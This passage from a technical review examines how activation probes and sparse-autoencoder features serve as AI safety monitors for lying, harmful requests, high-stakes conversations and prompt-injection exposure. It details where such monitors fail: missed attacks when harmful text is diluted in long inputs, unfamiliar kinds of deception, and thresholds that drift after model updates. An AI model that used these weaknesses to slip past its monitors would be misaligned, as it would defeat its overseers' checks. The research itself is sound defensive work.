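Poor transfer could mean that the SAE has no suitable feature or that the developer picked the wrong one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. The researchers looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Each training question came with a passage that might or might not contain the answer.

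On held-out questions of the same kind, the best single SAE features were right about 80% of the time and the raw-activation probe about 90%. Both were then tested on equations with missing values, questions about celebrities who might be unknown to the model, and two other question sets about passages.

Several SAE features and the raw probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the raw probe on one passage collection, and some did fairly well on celebrities, where the raw probe did badly. The SAE features did badly on the other passage collection, which has yes-or-no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on familiar questions but did not beat the best single feature on new ones.

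At an earlier layer, the researchers found features that worked well for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on the original training data had not selected them. Yoo and Skapars had the same difficulty with principal components.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in how many features the probe uses, how it combines tokens and what it competes against.

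| Study | SAE features used | Raw-activation baseline | Shift | Better on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | A few, last token | Logistic regression, last token | Language, names, harder examples | Raw, generally |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Linear probe | New datasets and jailbreaks | Raw, by a small margin |
| Bricken and colleagues | All, with an L1 penalty | Linear probe | Translation and encoding | SAE |
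| Bricken and colleagues | All, with an L1 penalty | Linear probe | Human-written prompts | Raw, slightly |
| Tillman and Mossing | About 1,000, maximum over tokens | Logistic regression, last token | Language, conversation format | Raw in two of four cases |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Mostly 1, last token | Linear probe | Other kinds of question | Mixed |

Pooling explains part of the disagreement. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum of each value across tokens helped SAE probes but hurt probes on raw activations. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens and positive where its concept appears, so its maximum over a conversation indicates whether the concept came up anywhere. The individual numbers in a raw activation have no such meaning, and taking the maximum of each one combines unrelated values from different tokens.

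A fair comparison of SAE probes with raw probes lets the raw probe combine tokens in a way that suits it. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on the last token alone, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they added a raw probe with attention pooling. Neither Bricken and colleagues nor Tillman and Mossing included such a probe, so some of the advantage they report for SAEs may come from pooling.

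The type of classifier also matters. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAE features beat raw activations at detecting AI-written text, both in training and on other subsets of the data. But the comparison used boosted decision trees, which split the data on one number at a time. This suits SAE features better than raw activations, where a concept is usually spread over many numbers. Bricken and colleagues also found that SAE features did better than raw activations in decision trees, but those trees did worse than logistic regression.

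The kind of shift explains less of the difference in results. Three of the studies changed the language of the text, but only Bricken and colleagues found a clear benefit from SAE features. They had trained their SAE on data with a high proportion of biology, so it may have learned more general features for the subject. Tillman and Mossing did not train theirs on data chosen for the task.

High probe accuracy with a few features is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones when probes used five features.

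### Removing features by their descriptions

SAE features may have an advantage over a raw probe because a developer can read the text that activates each feature, describe what the feature responds to, and remove features that seem incidental. Marks considers this a fairer use of SAEs than limiting the number of features, since it adds human knowledge that the training labels do not contain.

Kantamneni and colleagues used language models to help select features for three of the shifted tasks where SAE probes had done badly. For each task, they took the eight features with the largest differences between classes. One language model described the features from examples, and another ranked them by relevance, placing those that seemed likely to fail under the shift lower. The researchers then trained probes on between one and eight of the top-ranked features.

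Cutting the probe from eight features to one raised AUROC on new data by 0.024 for recognizing the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for an inference task. It apparently lowered AUROC by 0.077 on the third task, which was to tell whether a historical figure was a politician. The paper's main text calls this last change an increase, but that conflicts with its conclusion that the task needs all eight features and with the appendix, which states that pruning failed.

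Even the two gains are small. Each shifted test set had only 300 examples, so the gain of 0.024 may be due to chance. The ranking also used information about the shift that a developer may not have before deployment.

The "living room" task shows why removing irrelevant features was not enough. The top-ranked feature seemed right, since its description mentioned living rooms. Its AUROC was 0.99 on familiar English text but 0.64 on French text. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The description fit the examples used to write it but was too broad for the feature. The feature ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, scored 0.65 on the French text.

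Removing a feature that really is incidental can also lower test scores. When Bricken and colleagues removed the academic-formatting feature and retrained their classifier, performance stayed about the same on human-written prompts but fell on several synthetic datasets, where formatting still predicted the label. A developer who judged the change by the synthetic data would have put the feature back.

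Removal is most justified when the developer knows of an incidental feature but cannot separate it from the label by collecting better data. Marks describes a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies and relies on gender. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed its gender-related SAE features without data in which gender and profession were unrelated. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved effective too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Deleting words may be harder to apply to deception, because there is no list of words to delete for a feature such as obedience.

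### New combinations of known concepts

Poor transfer may instead occur because a linear probe is too simple to read the concept, whichever directions it uses. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that under superposition, where models represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, both linear probes and SAEs can fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

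For example, suppose a model represents three concepts with two numbers. Deception adds (1, 0) to the activation, finance adds (0, 1) and medicine adds (−1, 0.5). The training data contain lies about finance but none about medicine.

| Conversation | Activation | In training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, neither subject | (0, 0) | Yes |
| Honest, finance | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Honest, medicine | (−1, 0.5) | Yes |
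| Deceptive, finance | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Deceptive, medicine | (0, 0.5) | No |

A probe that flags every activation whose first number is above 0.5 labels all the training examples correctly but misses the lie about medicine. Retraining on that lie would not help, because the lie's activation is exactly halfway between those of two honest conversations. Any linear score for the lie is therefore the average of their scores, so if both honest conversations score below the threshold, the lie must as well.

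If each concept is either present or absent, the activation is still enough to identify which are present, because only deception plus medicine produces (0, 0.5). In a real model, concepts also vary in strength, so many combinations could produce the same activation. Finding the right one then depends on sparsity, the assumption that only a few concepts are active at once.

Under that assumption, a nonlinear method needs far fewer dimensions than a linear one to recover the concepts. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions.

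An SAE is nonlinear, but its encoder computes all the feature values in one step, with weights fitted to the combinations in its training data. If deception always came with finance there, the encoder may use signs of finance to detect deception. Per-example inference avoids this by solving a new problem for every activation:

minimize over z: ½‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the concept directions, and the solution z is a short list of concepts that together reproduce x. The researchers solve for z with FISTA, an algorithm that starts with every concept at zero and improves the list step by step.

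The tests used simulated activations, with certain combinations of concepts held out of training. With the true concept directions, FISTA's codes gave about 97% accuracy on the held-out combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. When the method had to learn the directions from data, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned the directions poorly and was less accurate than the linear probe.

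SAE features gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA while keeping its dictionary did not meaningfully improve recovery, because many of the learned directions were wrong. The main obstacle was therefore learning the dictionary.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, per-example inference with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6% for the raw-activation probe and 94.6% for the SAE. These tests used familiar data because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. They show that the method can run on a real model's activations, but its predicted advantage on new combinations hasn't been tested there.

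It is also unclear how often superposition causes deception monitors to fail, since Ying and colleagues found a linear direction that worked across their domains by training a joint probe. If a monitor still fails on new combinations after training on varied examples, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' argument becomes a more plausible explanation. Limiting the monitor to fewer directions would not help then, because per-example inference needs the whole activation to identify which concepts are present. This inference would also take far more computation than a linear probe, since the monitor would have to solve an optimization problem for every token.

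## The rival remedy: more varied training data and more capable probes

Suppose every lie in a probe's training set comes from a role-play template. A developer can restrict the probe so that it can't use features of the template, or can add honest role-play and lies told outside the template to the training set. The argument for changing the data is that the probe fails only because its training examples never separate lying from the template. If so, restricting the probe would discard useful signal to make up for a fault in the data.

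Some of the earlier evidence fits this view, since Ying and colleagues' joint probe used the full activation and worked across all its training domains. A related proposal is to give the probe more capacity, because a single weighted sum of the activation may be too simple to detect the behaviour.

### Monitors for very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested both remedies on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data covered short attacks, ordinary short prompts, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and multi-turn conversations. They kept long inputs, which take a lot of compute to train on, for testing. The long harmless prompts are mostly code and average more than 900,000 tokens, and the long attacks contain a short harmful request among similar code.

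A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones. With a single "head", or set of learned weights, its score is

f = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after it passes through a small neural network. The vector v scores the token, and q determines how much the token counts. The denominator is a sum over the whole prompt, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. In the earlier example, 10 harmful tokens score +5 and the rest score −1. If each harmful token has 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful tokens have 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, and the prompt's score is +2.6. In a 900,000-token prompt, they have 0.16% and the score is −0.99.

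Kramár and colleagues describe this problem as overtriggering, but in their results the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, and its errors on long prompts were missed attacks.

Their MultiMax design replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Each head takes its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up these scores. This avoids dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores high by chance, independently of the others, about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts would contain such a token, compared with 59% of 900,000-token prompts. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds using only short prompts, so the thresholds did not account for this.

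A compromise is to take an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and keep the highest average. A single odd token then has less effect on the result, but a harmful passage still raises it.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
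| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The last column covers nine test sets and penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data almost eliminated its failure on them, but training cost 22 times as much. The rolling-window probe did about as well without any long training examples. Both solutions require the developer to know that input length will vary, and to use that knowledge in choosing the training data or designing the probe. The rolling-window design assumes that harmful content is concentrated in a few neighbouring tokens.

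Neither solution reliably caught multi-turn attacks, where harmful intent emerges over several messages. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29%, while both missed about 9% of short attacks. The training mixture contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones, so adding a type of data may not help much if there are few examples of it. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable probe design and varied data.

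Probes designed for long inputs can be slightly less accurate on familiar data. On public datasets where training and test examples came from the same source, the attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.969 for versions with MultiMax pooling. A developer can therefore trade a little accuracy on familiar data for robustness by changing the pooling, while still using every dimension.

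The linear probe's results understate what linear probes can do. Its median AUROC was only 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression from earlier work on the same public datasets. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Better training might reduce the linear probe's other errors, but averaging would still dilute the signal.

### Synthetic data without giveaway words

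McKenzie and colleagues put most of their effort into the training data for detecting high-stakes conversations, where a model's answer could lead to serious harm. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, particular words revealed the label, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also trained a classifier that only counts words and used it to find and remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

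The resulting probes averaged an AUROC of more than 0.91 on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests involving software tools. This is good evidence that a raw-activation probe can transfer well without being restricted to a few dimensions. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes. High stakes may also be easier to detect than lying, because conversations about medicine or violence differ in their text, whereas a lie can look exactly like an honest answer.

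The filtering left some incidental features in place. The attention probe classified a harmless message about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in serious situations.

McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting raised average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Training first on synthetic data still helped when 256 of these examples were available. A restricted probe that needs no labels from the deployment setting is therefore most useful before deployment, or when nobody can label even a few dozen relevant cases.

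### Which kind of variety matters

Adding variety helps little if the new examples vary something that the data already control for. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance on other deception data, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

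This is unsurprising, because each fact appears with both an honest and a deceptive instruction, so a fact's subject cannot predict the label. The probe's input also omits the last five tokens of the response, which keeps the probe from learning whether the completed statement is true. Bajwa and Poesio use a similar design and exclude the system prompt from the probe's input, because the prompt's wording contains the label.

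Matched pairs still differ in their instructions, so a probe can learn to detect that the model was told to deceive rather than that it is lying. Natarajan and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B act as a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions that favoured protecting the company's reputation. Their generic probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not.

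They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and lying under pressure. The best single probe, chosen with a small set of labelled examples from three of the ten test datasets, averaged an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.689 for the generic probe. Choosing the best type-specific probe separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but this used the test labels. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so its selection was not just due to noise. However, selecting it still required labelled examples of the target.

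Natarajan and colleagues also generated a test set for each type of deception to choose the matching probe in advance. The chosen probe beat the generic probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the best three in eight. This somewhat supports using targeted data when the developer knows what kind of deception to expect. It is weaker evidence that a targeted probe would catch an unfamiliar kind. Even the 0.797 average is far below the near-perfect scores of probes trained on each target.

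### More examples from the same settings

A larger training set can reduce reliance on incidental features even if it contains no new kinds of data, most clearly when those features match the labels by chance. Suppose an activation contains 3,000 independent on/off features unrelated to the label. With 10 training examples, about six features will match the labels perfectly or exactly reverse them. With 20 examples, the expected number falls to 0.006. Collecting more lies does not help if the same template accompanies every one, because the template will still match the labels.

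Evidence that more data helps comes from monitoring AI agents that read emails, web pages and other tool outputs. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether the latest tool output contained an instruction planted by an attacker. They trained on eight combinations of agent instructions, tasks and attacks, and their strictest test used 16 combinations in which the instructions, task and attack were all new.

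With few training examples, a probe on Qwen3-8B was accurate on its training data but lagged on the strict test. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, and with 256 examples the probe reached an AUROC of 0.909 on the strict test. With the largest training set, it also reached 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks. Dong and colleagues interpret the narrowing gap as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts specific to its training data.

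More varied settings generally helped too, but sometimes very little. On the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, a probe trained on one setting scored 0.944 on the strict test, and one trained on all eight scored 0.949. The gain was larger across languages. A probe trained in English scored 0.975 on English and 0.940 on Chinese, while one trained on both languages scored 0.972 and 0.981. The two probes read different layers, so the added Chinese data may not explain the whole difference.

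These scores are somewhat optimistic because, for each model, the researchers reported the layer that did best on the strict test. The task is also easier than detecting deception in one respect, because the planted instruction is in the text the model has just read and the label does not depend on what the model intends to do.

### When unsafe examples are scarce

Researchers can realistically collect hundreds of examples of planted instructions because they can write them themselves. But a developer may have only a handful of confirmed cases of a model deliberately misbehaving, along with any number of ordinary conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether ordinary examples can make up for the shortage of positive ones. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect spam emails and on Llama-3.3-70B to detect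 dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positive and negative examples or a few positives with many negatives.

With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised average AUROC among the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, there was almost no gain. The benefit did not carry over reliably to spam probes tested on text messages. There, with 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered AUROC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059.

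Training a probe on more honest conversations can teach it how widely they vary. If some of them include role-play, they also weaken the probe's association between role-play and lying. But they cannot teach it how lies differ from one another. If all five known lies concern finance, the probe still has no example of a lie about anything else, even after training on thousands of honest conversations about other subjects.

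Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini generate more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised average AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some generated emails were nearly identical, and the probes may have learned the generator's style, an incidental feature introduced by the synthetic data. Spam is simple and well known, so a model may do much worse at generating examples of an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

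### What added capacity can and cannot do

A more capable probe can use combinations of numbers that a linear probe cannot. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, propose a truncated polynomial classifier, which starts with a linear probe and adds higher-order terms. For an activation z, the version with a quadratic term gives the score

s = b + w · z + zᵀWz

The quadratic term is the sum of Wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over every pair of dimensions i and j, so it can respond to two numbers being high together. The activations of Gemma-3-27B have 5,376 dimensions, so a full matrix W would have about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues reduce this by writing the term as

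zᵀWz = Σᵣ λᵣ(z · uᵣ)²

with 64 learned directions uᵣ. They add cubic and higher terms in the same way, up to the fifth power. Training fixes the linear part first and then fits each new term to improve on the terms before it. The operator can stop after any term to save computation, which is what "truncated" refers to.

In the earlier example of superposition, no linear probe could separate the lie about medicine, at (0, 0.5), from the honest conversations at (0, 0) and (0, 1). The quadratic score z₁ + z₂ − z₂² − 0.15 is 0.10 for the lie and −0.15 for both honest conversations, and it also labels the other two conversations correctly. But the training data contained no lies about medicine, and a linear rule already fit all of it, so nothing in that data favoured the quadratic rule. A more capable probe helps here only if the training data include an example that requires the added capacity.

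In their experiments with real data, Oldfield and colleagues trained their classifiers on WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and tested them on other collections. The table shows results for Gemma-3-27B. The neural network has about as many weights as the polynomial.

| Test | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, harmful prompts caught | 78.7% | 82.8% | 82.2% |
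| ToxicChat, harmless prompts flagged | 12.5% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| OpenAI moderation, harmful texts caught | 85.4% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI moderation, harmless texts flagged | 32.6% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful prompts caught | 99.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

The polynomial did better than the linear probe on every measure, so extra capacity does not always make transfer worse, although the difference on HarmBench was only two of 200 prompts. All three classifiers flagged about a third of the harmless texts in the OpenAI moderation set. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision on the new collections mainly to different definitions of harm. Adding capacity cannot fix a disagreement about labels, and neither can restricting a probe to fewer dimensions.

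Gains on familiar data did not always carry over in full to new data. For four models, Oldfield and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A neural-network probe averaged 1.3 points more than the linear probe on held-back training data, but only 0.5 more on the separate test set. The polynomial probe gained 1.3 points on the held-back data and 0.9 on the test set.

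On Qwen3-30B, added capacity improved validation scores but not test scores. The polynomial probe's F1 was 1.9 points higher than the linear probe's on validation data and the same on the test set. A neural network gained 1.8 points on validation data and nothing on the test set. A bilinear probe, which has only a quadratic term, gained 1.3 points on validation data but lost 0.7 on the test set. A developer choosing by validation score would have preferred all three to the linear probe, with no benefit on new prompts.

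All these probes had about 69,000 training examples, far more than most deception datasets contain. Oldfield and colleagues have not tested smaller training sets, where they expect their classifiers would need stronger regularization. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues found that the simpler mean-pooling probe did best on small datasets, while attention and softmax probes did best only above a minimum amount of data. Hollinsworth and colleagues detected lies that earlier probes had missed, but they used both larger probes and a much more varied collection of falsehoods, so the added capacity may explain only part of the improvement.

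### Varied data and restriction can do the same work

Adding data and removing directions both limit which weights a probe can use. In the earlier finance-and-cooking example, the classes lay 10 units apart along topic and 2 along deception. Let t be the probe's weight on topic and d its weight on deception. Now add a second dataset in which the lies are about cooking and the honest answers are about finance. The gaps between the average scores for lies and honest answers are

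first dataset: 10t + 2d

second dataset: −10t + 2d

Both gaps are positive only if d is positive and t is between -d/5 and d/5. For a weight vector of fixed length, the smaller of the two gaps is largest when t is zero. With little scatter, a maximum-margin probe trained on both datasets will therefore put almost no weight on topic, which makes it nearly the same as a probe restricted to the deception direction, where the weight on topic is zero by design.

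The two remedies differ in how they handle features that nobody has thought of. The second dataset stops the probe from relying on topic, because topic relates differently to the label there, but the probe can still rely on a role-play template that marks the lies in both datasets. Restricting the probe to three directions excludes thousands of others, possibly including the template's, without the developer having to identify the template. The restriction can also exclude part of the deception signal, which a raw probe trained on varied data could still use.

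Training on varied data requires the developer to predict what will change in deployment. Kramár and colleagues knew that inputs would get longer, and Natarajan and colleagues got their best results when they knew the type of deception. McKenzie and colleagues warn that developers must choose in advance which concepts to monitor, and that overlooking a relevant one leaves a blind spot. Restricting a probe to a few directions also requires foresight, because someone has to choose directions that keep information about the behaviour and exclude whatever will mislead the probe. This choice can go wrong too, as it did when persona contrasts that worked on Llama failed on Qwen.

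### A comparison with equal labelled data

The existing comparisons do not show which remedy is better for a given amount of labelled data. Al Zami and colleagues' pooled raw probe used labels from five datasets, while their persona contrast needed no labelled lies. Most other studies compare a restricted probe with a raw probe trained on the same single source, so they do not test a raw probe trained on the same number of labels from more varied data.

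A fair experiment would fix the number of labelled examples, say 600, and compare four linear probes:

| | 600 examples from one dataset | 120 examples from each of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | Raw, narrow data | Raw, varied data |
| A few chosen directions | Restricted, narrow data | Restricted, varied data |

The researchers would test every probe on a sixth dataset and repeat the experiment with each dataset held out in turn. All four probes should use the same layer and pooling method. Any labels used to choose directions, regularization or thresholds should count towards the 600, and none should come from the held-out dataset. The persona method needs someone to write characters, so the researchers should put comparable effort into the raw probes, for example by writing honest role-play. Two more probes with a quadratic term, one for each kind of data, would test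 whether added capacity helps only when the data are varied.

The most informative comparison is between the two probes trained on varied data. If restriction still improves transfer there, it must be removing incidental features that the five datasets share, or reducing noise that 600 examples cannot average out. Testing a random subspace of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. If restriction helps only with narrow data, a developer who can collect varied examples has little reason to use it. Repeating the experiment with only 10 unsafe examples in total would test the case where collecting them is hardest. Measuring recall at a 1% false positive rate would show whether either remedy works at a threshold an operator might use.

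## Evidence from deployment conditions: what lost accuracy costs

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one safe and one unsafe example, but almost all the traffic a deployed monitor receives is safe, and most of it is familiar. Most false alarms therefore come from ordinary conversations, while the worst harm may come from a rare conversation unlike anything in the training data. An operator cannot tell from an average AUROC over familiar and unfamiliar datasets how many unsafe cases a monitor will catch for a given number of false alarms.

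### An alarm budget for 10 million interactions a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million interactions a day, of which 100 are unsafe. A false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 1% produces about 100,000. Even if the monitor catches all 100 unsafe interactions, only about one alarm in 100 is real at the lower rate and one in 1,000 at the higher rate. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing 10,000 alarms takes about 830 hours, a day's work for roughly 100 people.

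The recalls below are invented. The raw-activation monitor is better on familiar unsafe cases and the restricted monitor is better on unfamiliar ones.

| Monitor and false positive rate | Familiar cases caught | Unfamiliar cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, 0.1% | 80% | 10% |
| Restricted, 0.1% | 50% | 30% |
| Raw, 1% | 95% | 25% |
| Restricted, 1% | 80% | 55% |

How many of the 100 unsafe cases each monitor catches depends on how many are unfamiliar.

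| Unfamiliar cases among the 100 | Raw, 0.1% | Restricted, 0.1% | Raw, 1% | Restricted, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66 | 46 | 81 | 75 |
| 40 | 52 | 42 | 67 | 70 |
| 80 | 24 | 34 | 39 | 60 |

With 40 unfamiliar cases, the raw monitor catches more unsafe cases if the operator can tolerate only 10,000 false alarms, and the restricted one catches slightly more if the operator can tolerate 100,000. The two monitors catch the same number when 60% of unsafe cases are unfamiliar at the stricter threshold, or 33% at the looser one. An operator cannot estimate the actual share from ordinary traffic, because most unsafe interactions could be unfamiliar even if only 1% of all interactions are, if attackers keep changing their methods.

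Familiar and unfamiliar cases may also differ in how much harm they do. With 20 unfamiliar cases and the stricter threshold, the restricted monitor misses 24 more familiar cases than the raw one and catches 4 more unfamiliar ones. It prevents more harm overall only if an unfamiliar case does more than six times as much harm as a familiar one.

These figures assume that both monitors' false positive rates stay the same on unfamiliar safe traffic, which favours the raw monitor. In the earlier two-feature example, the full classifier's false positive rate rose from 1% to 14% when the template lost its link to deception. If that happened in 5% of the traffic, its false alarms would rise from 100,000 to 165,000 a day, while the restricted classifier's would stay at 100,000.

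### Recall at strict thresholds

A small loss of AUROC can mean a large loss of recall. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared six ways of finding a direction that detects harmful requests, on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Three learned from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The first used the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The second started from that direction and adjusted it to maximize a smooth approximation of AUROC. The third scored each prompt by the angle between its activation and a learned direction. The paper also reports results for a direction found without harmful examples, the top principal component of harmless prompts.

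| Method | Average AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for AUROC | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |
| Top principal component | 0.665 | Below 5% on every model |

The difference of means is the more restricted of the top two methods. Its direction was on average only 9 degrees from the adjusted direction, and its AUROC was 0.007 lower, but it missed nine more harmful requests in every 100. This loss was measured partly on unfamiliar data, since 300 of the 670 harmful test prompts came from collections that the training set did not include. The difference of means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class, while the adjusted direction kept improving up to 100, so a developer with very few examples would probably lose less by using the difference of means.

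The test set had 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate allows only seven or eight false alarms, and a few odd prompts could move the threshold. Prompt format mattered more than the choice between the top two methods. On four chat models, a probe on the last token caught 69.3% of harmful requests when they were in plain text and 90.8% when they were in the model's chat format.

Gao allowed more false alarms but set each threshold on separate data, as an operator would have to. A monitor for high-stakes conversations that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of cases at the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate and 74% at the threshold set for 10%. A similar monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% and 78% at the thresholds set for the same two rates.

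In an exploratory test, Gao also retrained the activation monitor for refusals to rank well only at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by AUROC would have rejected the retrained monitor, which did better at that threshold. However, a version retrained for the 5% threshold reduced recall from 72% to 57%. A restricted probe with a slightly lower AUROC could likewise perform better or much worse in use, so the developer has to measure its recall at the threshold the operator will use.

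### How much safe data a threshold needs

An operator also needs enough safe examples to set a strict threshold. The strictest threshold that a sample can support is its highest safe score. Suppose the operator wants to be 95% sure that at most a share α of new safe examples will exceed it. The sample fails if all n of its examples score below the level that a share α of safe traffic exceeds, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that probability to 5% requires

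n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

This comes to 59 independent safe examples for a 5% false positive rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Mahadik and Skapars' test sets had at most 201 examples in total, too few by this standard to support a threshold for even a 1% false positive rate. More safe examples are usually easy to collect, but they have to resemble deployment traffic. In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to raise false alarms on 10% of tasks raised them on 18.7–20.0% of new tasks.

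The operator must also decide whether to count false alarms per check or per task, because an agent's task may involve many checks. If each of 10 independent checks has a 5% false positive rate, about 40% of safe tasks will trigger at least one alarm.

### When the model changes under the monitor

Developers often update a model after training its monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then kept the probes fixed while updating the models. Three kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes conversations and personal information, and a fourth separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trained matrices to the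 weights, did so in 43%. Applying LoRA to a quantized model did so in 54%.

Across all updates, the median AUROC of the high-stakes probes dropped by only 0.014, but their median recall at a 1% false positive rate dropped by almost 12 percentage points. Duan retrained a sample of probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models still contained the information the probes needed, but the useful direction had changed.

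Even if a probe still ranks conversations well, its old threshold may no longer work. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. But if the scores of safe conversations follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them, raising every score by one standard deviation increases that share to about 9%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests of frozen probes on 16 updates between public models, two of which they tested on two datasets. They set each probe's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate before the update and kept it fixed. After the update, the false positive rate had at least doubled in ten tests and fallen by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. For the service with 10 million interactions a day, that would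 mean about 1.5 million daily false alarms instead of 100,000. In the test where the false positive rate fell by more than half, the probe's recall dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

Nine of the ten increases came from updates to base models, which have not yet had chat training, so routine updates to a working assistant may do less damage. Shire and Kim also tested a simple repair. They rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine tests of this repair. The repair needs no new labels, but if the probe has become worse at separating the classes, resetting the threshold does not fix that.

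### Do compact probes age better?

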